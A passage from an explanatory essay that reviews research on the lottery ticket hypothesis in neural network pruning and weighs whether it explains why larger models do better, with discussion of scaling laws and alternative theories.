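The first serious challenge concerned the learning rate. In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the comparison between original and redrawn starting weights on CIFAR-10. They pruned VGG-16, a relative of VGG-19, by 95% in a single round. At a learning rate of 0.01, the original weights gave 92.58% accuracy and redrawn ones 91.83%, which agrees with Frankle and Carbin. At the standard rate of 0.1, they gave 93.18% and 93.05%, a difference within the variation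 between runs. The redrawn network at the higher rate also beat the winning ticket at the lower one, so the original weights helped only at a learning rate that gave worse results.

Liu, Sun and colleagues also deleted whole filters (groups of weights that work together) rather than individual weights, and found no advantage for the original starting values at either learning rate. Frankle and Carbin replied that very large networks can tolerate redrawn weights up to some level of pruning, beyond which the starting values matter. They pointed to their VGG-19 tickets, which had lost up to 98.5% of their weights. The reply is reasonable, but it narrows their claim to extreme pruning with a carefully chosen learning rate.

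Liu, Sun and colleagues claimed more broadly that many pruned networks do just as well when trained from scratch with new weights. This claim also has limits, since *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) reports that several newer pruning methods beat training from new weights.

In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) tried larger tasks. They used ResNet-50, a 25-million-weight classifier, on ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs, and a transformer on machine translation. They deleted between 50% and 98% of the weights and trained several copies at each level. Resetting the remaining weights to their starting values never produced a network as accurate as one pruned gradually during training. Giving them new random starting values didn't either, even with twice as many training steps. They thought both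 methods most likely failed because the tasks were difficult and the models were large.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, confirmed the failure and partly solved it. They reset the surviving weights to their values from slightly after the start of training, rather than from the start itself. The table gives the accuracies they reported for severely pruned networks, in per cent.

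| Network and images | Full network | Survivors reset to the start | Survivors redrawn | Random mask | Share of training before rewinding works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 98.3 | 98.2 | 97.5 | 96.7 | none |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.7 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 88.6 | about 0.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 89.4 | about 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1 | 73.7 | 73.4 | 73.1 | about 5.5% |
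| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 78.1 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 75.2 | about 3.5% |

Only LeNet has a winning ticket in the original sense. In the two ImageNet networks, the supposed tickets did barely better than random masks. But when Frankle and colleagues rewound ResNet-50 to the weights it had after five passes through the training images, the subnetwork reached full accuracy.

They explained the pattern with a test of how much chance affects a training run. Take a network at some point in training, make two copies, and finish training each with the images in a different random order. Call the final weights W₁ and W₂, then measure the error of every blend

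W(α) = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, for α between 0 and 1.

If the blends are about as accurate as the two finished networks, the copies are linearly mode connected, meaning that both runs reached the same region of good solutions. If the error rises in between, the runs ended up in separate regions. Frankle and colleagues called a network stable if the highest error among the blends was less than 2 percentage points above the average error of the two finished networks.

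LeNet was stable from the start, but the larger networks were unstable at first, and their blends did no better than random guessing. The full ResNet-20 became stable after 3% of training and the full ResNet-50 after 20%. The severely pruned subnetworks became stable sooner, and they matched the full network's accuracy only when they were stable. A mask from one training run therefore seems to help another run only when both are heading for the same region.

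This explains well when the method works, but it also weakens the lottery picture. By epoch 5, thousands of training steps have shaped ResNet-50's weights, so they are no longer random. Frankle and colleagues themselves stopped using the term "winning ticket" for rewound subnetworks. The failed search doesn't rule out the original hypothesis, though, since some other method might produce a mask that works from the very start of training on ImageNet.

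Judging claims about tickets also requires knowing how much of the network was pruned. Random masks also preserved full accuracy in VGG-16 when more than 16.8% of the weights remained, and in ResNet-20 when more than 80% remained. So a report that half of a network's weights are enough may show only that the network was bigger than its task required.

### What the mask contains

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, tested which parts of the procedure mattered on the small networks. The sizes of the starting weights did not matter much. The networks did nearly as well with redrawn weights as with the originals if each weight kept its original sign, positive or negative. They also did nearly as well when the weights kept their signs but were all set to a single constant size. Brix, Bahar and Ney (2020), in *Successfully Applying the Stabilized Lottery Ticket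 Hypothesis to the Transformer Architecture*, also found that sign mattered more than size in translation models.

Zhou and colleagues then compared freezing the deleted weights at zero with freezing them at their starting values. Using the starting values worked clearly worse, except at high levels of pruning, which suggests that deletion does more than remove useless connections. They describe masking as a form of training, because many of the deleted weights had been moving towards zero during training anyway and setting them to zero completed that change.

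Paul and colleagues gave a geometric version of this idea in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a 2023 conference paper. Fixing most weights at zero confines training to a thin slice of the space of possible weights. They found that the mask selects a slice that passes through the low-error region reached in the previous round, and that gradient descent can return to that region from an early point in training. The mask therefore partly records where earlier training ended, which makes it hard to treat a winning ticket as something that the random starting weights contained by luck and training only uncovered.

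### Subnetworks that work without training their weights

If masking is a form of training, masking alone should make a random network more accurate. Zhou and colleagues tested this by applying masks from trained networks to the untrained originals. Random guessing is 10% accurate on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their best simple rule, which kept weights that were large after training and had not changed sign, reached 80% on MNIST and 24% on CIFAR-10. Replacing the random weights with constants of the same sign raised accuracy to as much as 86% and 41%.

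*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) went much further with an algorithm called edge-popup. Each weight keeps its random value throughout training and has a separate score. The network uses only the weights with the highest scores in each layer, for example the top 30%. Gradient descent adjusts the scores, raising a weight's score when using that weight would reduce the loss. A weight that falls out of the top group can return if its score rises enough.

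On ImageNet, edge-popup kept 20.6 million of the 69 million weights in a random Wide ResNet-50, and the resulting subnetwork reached 73.3% accuracy. A trained ResNet-34, with 21.8 million weights, scores the same, but a trained Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1%. The subnetwork's accuracy also depended on how the random weights were chosen. It was 73.3% when all the weights in a layer had the same size and differed only in sign, but 67.95% when they were drawn from a normal distribution with the same variance. *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms* (2025) found that edge-popup was noticeably less accurate than ordinary training even on small artificial datasets.

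Training selects these subnetworks, so it is misleading to call them untrained, as people often do. Edge-popup runs gradient descent on 69 million scores, one for each weight, using the ImageNet training images. Recording which 30% of the weights to keep takes about 61 million bits, or 7.6 megabytes, and all the network's information about the task comes from that choice. The result shows that choosing weights can achieve much of what adjusting them does, which is surprising, but a random network still doesn't recognise anything until training has chosen which weights to keep.

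Ramanujan and colleagues gave an informal reason to expect good subnetworks. Suppose a network has S subnetworks, each with a tiny probability q of being good. The chance that none is good is (1 − q)^S, which becomes negligible as S grows, and S grows extremely fast with network size. This calculation treats the subnetworks as independent, although they share most of their weights.

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) gives a proof for target networks with l layers and weights within certain bounds. For any such target and any error ε, a random network with 2l layers and enough width will, with high probability, contain a subnetwork whose output differs from the target's by at most ε on every allowed input. The required width is polynomial in the target's dimensions and 1/ε. The number of weights in the subnetwork is within a constant factor of the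 number in the target.

The main idea of the proof is to copy each weight of the target by searching many random weights for one that is close enough, then deleting the rest. For a neuron with d inputs and an allowed error of ε, a random candidate is close enough with probability of order ε/d, so the search needs many more than d/ε candidates. With 1,000 inputs and an error of 0.01, d/ε is 100,000. The extra layers are needed because these neurons cannot output negative numbers, so the copy needs one path for positive values and another for negative ones.

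Later in 2020, Pensia and colleagues showed that a much narrower random network is enough. They approximated each target weight with a sum of several random weights instead of a single one. Twenty random numbers have about a million (2^20) subsets, and at least one subset will usually have a sum very close to any target within range. The number of random weights needed for each target weight therefore grows with the logarithm of 1/ε rather than with 1/ε. On their bound, the random network must still be twice as deep as the target, but it only needs to be wider by a factor that grows logarithmically with the target's size.

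In 2021, Diffenderfer and Kailkhura proposed a stronger, multi-prize version of the hypothesis, in which a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that matches a trained dense network without any training of its weights, even when each weight can take only two values. Their experiments on image classifiers supported this. The result is less surprising given the earlier findings about signs, because Ramanujan and colleagues had already got their best results with weights that differed only in sign.

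These theorems apply to every target of a given size, so a sufficiently large random network contains close copies of terrible classifiers as well as excellent ones. Choosing among them is hard. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding the best subnetwork for every kind of data, because such an algorithm would also solve the general problem of training small networks, which is known to be computationally hard. In practice, gradient descent often does well anyway, both on weights and on scores. The theorems don't explain why, or show whether ordinary training works by finding a ticket.

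### Language models

There is less evidence on language models. In an early study, Gale, Elsen and Hooker failed to find tickets in a translation transformer. Brix and colleagues had more success with a stabilised version of the method, which resets the surviving weights to their values from the start of training or shortly afterwards. It performed about as well as standard pruning on translation from English into German and French, with up to 85% of the weights removed.

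In 2020, Chen, Frankle and colleagues looked for tickets in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They found subnetworks that could match the full model on a range of language tasks with between 40% and 90% of the weights removed. However, these subnetworks started from BERT's pretrained weights. The result shows that a model already trained on language can adapt to a new task with fewer weights, but not that a random network can learn language with fewer weights.

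The same applies to recent work on reinforcement learning in post-training, where a program checks a model's answers and rewards the correct ones. Mukherjee and colleagues reported in 2025 that this training can change every parameter but effectively changes only 5% to 30% of them. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) then tested what happens when training is restricted from the start to a small random selection of parameters. They used three small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, and tasks in school mathematics and alphabetical sorting.

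Training a random 1% of the parameters worked at least as well as training all of them for nearly all of the 20 selections tested. Any two selections had only about half a per cent of their parameters in common, as expected by chance. Performance held up until the selection shrank to about 0.05% of the parameters, and fell sharply at 0.01%. But the small selections needed learning rates at least a hundred times higher, and their training runs collapsed more often.

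Adewuyi and colleagues suggest that each step of this kind of training can change the model's behaviour in only a few independent directions, so that almost any large enough random selection covers them. They estimated about 44 such directions in one model with 490 million parameters. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from small models and runs of only 100 to 150 steps.

The word "ticket" doesn't fit these reinforcement learning experiments well. In Frankle and Carbin's experiments, the deleted weights are zero and the small network works without them. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the other 99% of the parameters keep their pretrained values and still take part in every computation, so the mask limits only what training can change. And if almost any random selection of parameters works, the selected ones are not special in the way a winning ticket is supposed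 to be. The finding is evidence of how little reinforcement learning adjusts a pretrained model, not of how the model acquired its abilities.

Repeating the original experiment on a large language model would be extremely expensive, because fifteen rounds of pruning take sixteen complete training runs and no shortcut has worked as well. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still listed efficiency and scalability among the open problems.

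### Frankle's own assessment

Frankle now describes the hypothesis modestly, as "a small insight into how neural networks might learn" (interview with Scallan, *Embracing empiricism*, 2026). He still thinks that a network may not need more capacity to learn something than to represent it once learned, and that small networks could train "from the beginning or near the beginning" if their weights were set to the right values. But he has seen no better way of finding those values than the original brute-force method, which requires training the large network first. Even after a winning ticket is found, the gain in speed is small, because today's chips are built for full tables of numbers and can't easily skip scattered zeros.

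When Frankle sees new papers on finding tickets, he generally tells people to work on something more relevant. "I don't think this is a problem worth working on today," he said. He thinks the lasting influence of the lottery ticket work was helping to make purely experimental research on neural networks respectable, and that this mattered more than any specific finding about their size.

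## Whether lottery tickets explain why larger models do better

Despite Frankle's doubts about ticket research, other people still use tickets to explain why larger models do better. Step 2 of the argument requires that ordinary training finds good subnetworks and that larger networks contain better ones. Experiments on subnetworks trained alone don't establish either claim.

### The case for the explanation

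A network with N weights has 2^N subnetworks, because each weight can be kept or deleted. Frankle and Carbin's conjecture relies on this large number of candidates. But *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, an online survey of the evidence, quotes a passage from their paper that compares only a full network with what remains of it after pruning. Step 2 extends the comparison to a large network and a still larger one, which is a different claim.

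*The Scaling Hypothesis* makes that larger claim. In Branwen's account, a big model works as an ensemble, a group of models that pool their outputs. Many of the sub-models inside it have only memorised examples, but they err in different ways, so their errors largely cancel and simple solutions prevail. Small models fall short because the sub-models that memorise or rely on superficial patterns learn quickest, and a small model with little data gets no further. When the data are larger and more varied, general solutions predict better than memorised ones. A table of tens of thousands of sums may take up no more room in the network than a general procedure for addition, but no table can cover all the arithmetic on the internet, so the sub-model that adds eventually predicts better. The essay suggests that GPT-3 found sub-models that learn new tasks from examples in the prompt, and that GPT-2,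 with 1.5 billion parameters, was too small or too briefly trained to find them.

This account combines selection, in which more candidates make it likelier that one of them solves the problem, with averaging, in which more members make the pooled answer less noisy. According to the essay, larger models do better only with enough data and compute, so the account gives no reason to expect much from extra parameters alone.

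The conjecture would also explain how networks build complicated parts. Language models develop an induction circuit, made of two components, each of which lowers the loss only when the other is present. Gradient descent makes small changes that help immediately, so it is hard to see how it could build either component first. If the random starting weights already contain a crude version of one component, the other becomes slightly useful at once, and the two can improve together. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, suggested this explanation. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* points out that his explanation assumes the conjecture and that other explanations exist, so the circuit isn't evidence that the conjecture is true.

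Kokotajlo (2020) raised this question in *Does the lottery ticket hypothesis suggest the scaling hypothesis?*, posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. At the time, he understood the lottery ticket hypothesis to mean that a random network contains a subnetwork that is already decent at the task, and that training reinforces this subnetwork while damping down the others. By the scaling hypothesis he meant that, within five years, many architectures besides the transformer would also turn out to improve substantially with size, which is narrower than the definition used here.

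### The best of many draws

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, answered that it depends on how the quality of tickets varies. If the distribution has a short tail, so that the best tickets are only a little better than good ones, performance would still improve with network size, but very slowly. If it has a long tail, so that rare tickets are far better than the rest, adding tickets would continue to improve performance a lot.

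A rough calculation shows how much depends on the tail. Demski gave no formulas, and the numbers here are only illustrations. Suppose that each ticket is an independent random draw and that the trained network is as good as its best ticket. The best of n draws lies near the level that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/n. For a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding x standard deviations is roughly e^(−x²/2). Setting this equal to 1/n gives

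x ≈ √(2 ln n)

If ticket quality is normally distributed, the best of a million draws is about 5.3 standard deviations above average and the best of a billion about 6.4, so a thousand times as many tickets improve the best one by only 22%. If instead the chance of exceeding x is 1/x², a power-law tail with exponent 2, the best of n draws is about √n. Going from a million draws to a billion then raises the best from 1,000 to about 31,600, a 32-fold gain.

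*Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* reports an objection from the commenter dsj that the number of tickets grows exponentially with network size, not in proportion to it. With 2^N draws, even a normal distribution gives a best ticket of √(2N ln 2), or about 1.2 × √N. The table shows how much the best ticket improves under each assumption when a network grows from a million weights to a billion.

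| Tail of ticket quality | One ticket per weight | 2^N tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.22 times | about 32 times |
| Power law, exponent 2 | about 32 times | a number with about 150 million digits |

On dsj's assumption, larger networks should contain much better tickets even if the tail is short. But the absurd figure in the last cell is a reason to doubt the calculation. Like Ramanujan and colleagues' informal argument, it treats the subnetworks as independent draws. They are not independent, because two random subnetworks that each keep half of the weights share about half of their weights, and all 2^N subnetworks draw on the same N random numbers.

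How much the overlap matters depends on how the weights combine. If each weight added a fixed amount, drawn from a normal distribution, to a subnetwork's quality, the best subnetwork would keep exactly the weights that add a positive amount. Its advantage in standard deviations would still grow as √N, but would be only about half as large as for independent draws. In real networks, however, the value of a weight depends on which other weights are present, and there may be far fewer independent tickets than subnetworks. If the number of independent tickets grows only in proportion to network size, the tail matters as much as Demski said.

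Harder tasks may also need larger tickets. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* notes that people usually train bigger models on more complex tasks, and asks how quickly the smallest adequate ticket grows as the task gets harder. That growth could cancel much of the benefit of having more candidates. If a ticket needs k weights to have the right sign, and each has it with probability one half, a random candidate succeeds with probability 2^(−k). Each candidate's chance of success then falls exponentially as k grows, so even an exponential increase in the number of candidates may only offset that fall.

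The exchange also gave no rule for converting ticket quality into training loss. In the corrected Chinchilla fit, the part of the loss that depends on model size falls as N^(−0.35). Different choices of the tail, the number of independent tickets and the conversion rule can produce that curve, a steeper one, or one that soon flattens. The lottery picture is therefore compatible with continued scaling, but it doesn't provide the prediction that step 2 was supposed to supply.

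Demski asked a question related to Kokotajlo's, about how variance changes as networks grow. One reply cited a paper that seemed to find that variance first rises with width, then falls in very large networks. If so, luck would matter less in the largest networks, which fits the averaging explanation better than the lottery one. Branwen cautioned that researchers in this area use "variance" in several senses.

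### Whether ordinary training finds a ticket

All these calculations assume that training ends up using the best ticket. In support, Kokotajlo argued that if one subnetwork does well at the start and another does well at the end, the simplest explanation is that they are the same. Researchers find the starting ticket by rewinding the trained one, so if the two were different, training would have to have destroyed the original and built a new one in exactly the same place.

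Filan, replying under Kokotajlo's question, said he thought exactly this happened. Training takes a long time, and the weights in a ticket change in response to all the other weights, which are similar in size. Many different networks can also do well at the same task, so he saw no reason to assume that training reliably arrives at any particular one.

He then identified the flaw in the argument. Kokotajlo had been attributing the properties of two different subnetworks to one. In Frankle and Carbin's experiments, the rewound ticket is easy to train but does not perform well before training. In the later work on the multi-prize hypothesis, the ticket does perform well without training, but researchers find it by a method other than rewinding a trained network.

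Kokotajlo accepted this and added a note to his question saying Filan had convinced him that his understanding was importantly wrong, or at least went well beyond the evidence. The exchange was informal, and Filan said he was relying on abstracts and a quick look at the multi-prize paper. But Filan's distinction is correct, and it removes the main reason for thinking that the hypothesis implies the conjecture.

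Filan also said he would have been persuaded if rewinding a trained and pruned network gave a ticket that worked immediately, because it would then be too great a coincidence for the starting and finished networks to be unrelated. He would still want to compare their weights, which is difficult because networks with different weights can compute the same function. With ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it doesn't change what the network computes.

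Zhou and colleagues came closest to the result Filan wanted by applying masks to untrained networks. The masks made the networks far more accurate than guessing on handwritten digits, but the gain over guessing was much smaller on small colour photographs. Something about the trained network is therefore already present in the starting weights, but on the harder task it is a small part of what training achieves. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* suggests a stronger test of whether rewinding and direct search produce nearly the same subnetwork.

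The same survey describes an argument from John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, that gives a reason to expect that they won't. Suppose a subnetwork recognises dogs once a mask has removed everything else. In the full network, its neurons still receive signals from all the other weights, so they don't respond to dogs. Gradient descent strengthens whatever already correlates with the right answer, so we shouldn't expect it to strengthen these neurons. On Wentworth's view, choosing the mask is itself a form of optimisation, which produces the dog detector rather than uncovering an existing one.

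This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' description of masking as training. A defender of the conjecture could reply that Wentworth's standard is too strict, since gradient descent can also use a faint signal spread across many neurons. But such a signal is very different from a subnetwork that is already good at the task.

Wentworth proposed a different set of tickets. If training moves the weights only slightly, from θ₀ to θ₀ + Δθ, a linear approximation describes the trained network well:

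f(x, θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + Δθ · ∂f/∂θ(x, θ₀)

Every choice of Δθ gives a function of the input x, and the set of all these functions is the parameter tangent space. Consider a single neuron that outputs v × tanh(w × x) and starts with v = w = 1. If training changes v by a and w by b, the approximation is

tanh(x) + a × tanh(x) + b × x × (1 − tanh²(x))

Wentworth treats the functions that different values of a and b produce as the tickets. The random starting weights determine which functions are available. Training then eliminates those that don't match the data and settles on one of the rest more or less at random.

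A larger network has more parameters, so its approximation has more adjustable terms and can usually fit more functions. This could help explain why larger networks do better, but it has little in common with the original lottery ticket hypothesis, because it doesn't involve a small winning subnetwork.

The alternative also depends on the weights moving very little during training, which critics doubt. One commenter on *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* pointed to evidence that the linear approximation performs substantially worse than real training even in plain multilayer networks. Another doubted that it applies to the latest language models. In the idealised theory of infinitely wide networks, each neuron computes the same function after training as before, so the theory can't explain how networks learn new features. These are serious problems for the tangent-space picture, but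 Wentworth's objection to the conjecture doesn't depend on that picture.

### Averaging tickets in a small network

Liu and Tegmark (2023), in *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling*, tried to derive a scaling law from lottery tickets. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 50 neurons to compute y = x², training 1,000 networks from different random starts at each width. With SiLU, a smooth activation function, the median error fell in inverse proportion to the width. With ReLU, it first fell in inverse proportion to the fourth power of the width, as an existing theory predicted, and then slowed to the same rate as with SiLU.

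To find out why, Liu and Tegmark trained 1,000 networks with only two hidden neurons. The networks' errors clustered around a few levels, and in the cluster with the lowest error, the two neurons were mirror images of each other. This makes the network give the same output for x and −x, as squaring requires. Since a network needed some luck to end up this way, they called these pairs lottery tickets. A network with 10,000 hidden neurons was also full of mirror-image neurons, which suggests that it contains many tickets and averages them.

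Averaging would explain the law. If n tickets have independent errors of equal size that are zero on average, the mean squared error of their average is 1/n of a single ticket's. If n is also proportional to the network's width, the error is inversely proportional to the width. To test this, Liu and Tegmark compared each network with a combination of two networks half as wide. The single network did about as well as the combination at widths of 20 and 40 but better at widths of 2 and 4, so averaging doesn't fully explain why very small networks improve with width.

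Liu and Tegmark's tickets are solutions that appear in trained networks. The network uses all of them, so unlike in Frankle and Carbin's work, no single ticket is the winning one. Liu and Tegmark report that their tickets are highly correlated, so n has to mean the number of independent tickets. In their theory, this number grows no faster than the width, which supports the objection to counting all 2^N subnetworks, at least for this small problem.

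Liu and Tegmark then applied the theory to language models. When developers enlarge a transformer's width and depth together, its parameter count N grows roughly as the cube of its width, so the theory predicts that loss falls as N^(−1/3). This is close to Chinchilla's published exponent of 0.34, but Liu and Tegmark said the match might be pure coincidence. The single-cell study gives some reason to think so, because its exponent was more than twice as large, and a mechanism that always gives one third would need a further assumption to explain that.

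The theory also requires the tickets to have no error in common, because averaging can't remove an error they all share. In some of Liu and Tegmark's tests, the loss levelled off for this reason. Most importantly, a note at the top of their paper now says the theory "is questionable" and that they are trying to fix it, although the empirical results still stand.

Even a repaired theory would give limited support to the argument for short timelines. Averaging many noisy solutions makes answers more accurate, but it doesn't explain well how a model could gain a skill that none of the solutions has. Liu and Tegmark themselves call ensembling trivial in some sense, since anyone can train two half-sized networks separately and combine them.

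### A theorem that makes size less important

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Universal Compression Theory for Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Neural Scaling Laws*, proved a version of the lottery ticket hypothesis that counts against the idea that size itself makes larger models better. They start from the fact that swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change the network's output. A layer of d neurons therefore behaves like an unordered collection of d points, each being the list of m weights attached to one neuron.

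When d is large, the points are so crowded that a few can stand in for a whole cluster. Wang and colleagues delete most of the neurons in the cluster and give the rest extra weight, chosen so that certain averages over the cluster, known as moments, stay the same. For smooth functions, matching enough moments makes the error tiny. They prove that this can reduce d neurons to a number proportional to (ln d)^m, with an error that vanishes as d increases.

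The method also works before training. Standard training rules treat all neurons alike, so the trained network also depends only on the unordered collection of starting points. With suitably rescaled gradients, the compressed network then learns in nearly the same way as the original. Wang and colleagues call this the dynamical lottery ticket hypothesis. Frankle and Carbin had to train the full network to find which weights to keep, but this compression requires no training.

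In one experiment, Wang and colleagues compressed a network from 10,000 neurons to 1,000 and trained both versions on 100,000 noisy examples of a function of two variables. The two versions had nearly identical losses throughout training. In another experiment, compressing networks of width d to a width of about 16√d doubled the exponent of the scaling law. In theory, stronger compression could replace the power law with a curve that falls much faster.

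These networks had very few weights per neuron, and the guarantee weakens quickly as m increases. For a layer of a million neurons, ignoring constants, (ln d)^m is about 190 when m is 2 but about 250 billion when m is 10, so the theorem no longer guarantees any compression. Neurons in large language models have thousands of weights each. Wang and colleagues note that language data seem to have an effective dimension of only about 10, which may make compression easier than the number of weights suggests. By this calculation, even 10 is too high for the bound to help, but compression might work better in practice than the bound guarantees, as it did in their experiments. They also leave open how far deep networks can shrink, and they describe their algorithm as too slow and memory-intensive in high dimensions.

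If the result extended to language models, it would suggest that large networks do well because their neurons cover the range of useful possibilities densely, with much redundancy, and not because training has more candidates to choose from. A small network with well-chosen starting weights could then do the same job. If developers could reach the same loss with far smaller networks, they would reach any given loss sooner, so this wouldn't be an argument for long timelines.

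### Task experts around pretrained models

The experiments that come closest to testing step 2 on language models all start after pretraining. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, took Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, added a little random noise to every weight, and measured how well the altered models did on reasoning tasks. They define the solution density δ(m) as the probability that a random change raises the score s by at least m:

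δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Here θ stands for the pretrained weights and ε for normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.005.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of altered models that matched or beat the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. The share that improved accuracy by a set margin, such as 5%, also increased with size. The alterations were more specialised in larger models, in that those that helped most on one task were less likely to help most on another. Gan and Isola describe large pretrained models as surrounded by a thicket of task experts, which are rare around small models.

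The most striking of these figures partly measure robustness to noise. If noise raised and lowered accuracy equally often, about half of the altered models would match or beat the original. So the rise from 0% to 64% may mostly mean that noise that ruins a small model does little harm to a large one. The rise in the share of altered models that beat the original by a clear margin is better evidence that good solutions become more common as models grow.

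Gan and Isola turned the finding into a training method called RandOpt, which generates up to 5,000 altered models, scores each on 200 examples, keeps the best 50 and takes a majority vote of their answers. With equal training compute, it mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods, although those methods usually got only one attempt at each question. On Countdown, RandOpt failed with a 0.1-billion-parameter GPT-2 model, helped slightly at 0.5 billion parameters, and began to help a lot at around 1.5 billion. It scored close to zero at every size when applied to networks with no pretraining.

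The failure without pretraining limits what thickets can contribute to step 2, which is about random starting weights. Gan and Isola say that their results are compatible with the lottery ticket hypothesis but suggest a qualitatively different situation after pretraining. Size alone isn't enough to produce a thicket either. Gan and Isola say in the abstract of the conference version that task experts are also extremely rare around insufficiently trained models. In a small experiment on predicting curves, a thicket appeared when pretraining covered several kinds of curve, but not when it covered only straight lines, which suggests that varied training data matter too.

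Some of the experts' gains come from fixing the format of answers. When RandOpt raised a 3-billion-parameter model to 86.7% on GSM8K, 19 percentage points came from questions where the original model had found the right answer but written it in the wrong format, and another 12.3 points came from questions it had answered incorrectly.

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains and then obtained similar ones without altering any weights. They added a random bias to the model's output scores, so that each copy consistently favoured some tokens over others, and kept the same selection and voting steps. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% when they added noise to all the weights. When they repeated the comparison under the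 original conditions with 5,000 copies, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task.

Dufour and colleagues conclude that varied outputs, selection and voting are enough to produce the gains. They don't rule out useful structure near the pretrained weights, but RandOpt's success is no longer good evidence for it. The rise in density with model size was measured separately and is now the stronger evidence.

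Experts can be common near the pretrained weights and still be hard to pick out before the final test. In a later audit, *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, Lžičař tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown and compared unrestricted random changes to the weights with changes confined to a few fixed directions. The restricted search did better in two test windows and worse in two others, and the result depended on the rule for selecting a winner.

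Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, suggest why small changes can help. They adapted 18 language models to 17 tasks by adding one constant vector to each layer. Mean accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, about the same as with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trained more than 200 times as many parameters in one of the models. Since the vectors are the same for every input, any difference between the answers to two questions has to come from the frozen model. Gröger and colleagues infer that the model already had the ability and only needed a constant shift to use it, and they think the same principle explains thickets.

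If they are right, a thicket consists of many different pushes that happen to work, and the abilities come from pretraining. That leaves the original question unanswered, because step 2 was meant to explain why pretraining gives larger models more abilities.

### From tickets to a date

None of the works discussed here uses lottery tickets to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. *The Scaling Hypothesis* takes its dates from trends in computing. It cites decades-old projections by Hans Moravec and others, who extrapolated curves like Moore's law and expected computing to be cheap enough for the first sub-human systems in the 2020s. The five years in Kokotajlo's definition of the scaling hypothesis referred to improvements in other architectures, not to transformative AI.

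To predict when transformative AI will arrive from the lottery ticket hypothesis, a forecaster would need to know how many independent tickets a network of a given size contains, how their quality varies, and what loss and abilities the best one would produce. The research above doesn't give these numbers for any language model. Until someone finds them, confidence that loss will keep falling beyond the measured range has to come from the loss measurements or from a different theory.

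## Other explanations of why larger models learn more

Several theories derive scaling power laws without relying on the lottery ticket hypothesis. Some start from the statistics of the training data, and others from how a network stores what it has learned. They differ on what a larger model gains, and that difference matters more than the exact slope of the scaling curve for judging whether transformative AI could arrive within a few years.

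### Dividing the data more finely

In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues distinguished two regimes. In the variance-limited regime, researchers hold either the model size or the dataset fixed and make the other very large. The network's output approaches a limit, and the remaining error is random variation that shrinks in proportion to 1/dataset size or 1/network width. The exponent is therefore 1 regardless of the data. Experiments closely matched this prediction, but they used networks of about 1,000 parameters or training sets of about 100 examples.

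The resolution-limited regime is closer to how developers train large models. Here either data or model size is the bottleneck, and the other is effectively unlimited. Bahri and colleagues assume that real data lie on a smooth surface of d dimensions within the much larger space of possible inputs. The network divides this surface into regions and makes a separate prediction in each. Halving the width of the regions takes 2^d times as many parameters or examples. If the network draws a straight line through each region, its error grows as the square of the region's width and its squared error as the fourth power, which gives

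L − E ∝ N^(−4/d)

and the same exponent for data. When a second network generated the data, so that the researchers could choose d, the exponents matched 4/d closely. On ordinary image datasets the relation was less clear. Grouping the images into fewer classes didn't change the exponent but adding noise to them did, which suggests that the slope depends on the inputs more than on the task.

Solving the formula for the number of dimensions in language gives about 11.5 with the corrected Chinchilla exponent for parameters and about 53 with the 2020 exponent. The estimates differ largely because the later fit includes a floor on the loss, so neither is very reliable.

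On this theory, the power law continues as long as larger models are resolving the same surface more finely. The theory doesn't predict what abilities finer resolution brings. Bahri and colleagues suggest that one might count only improvements beyond simple extrapolation as real progress.

### Learning skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces called quanta, such as a fact or a procedure for addition. A network either has a quantum or lacks it. Some quanta help predict many tokens and others very few, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first.

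Suppose that the frequency with which quanta are useful follows a power law, as word frequencies do under Zipf's law. The k-th most useful quantum then helps with a share of tokens

p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

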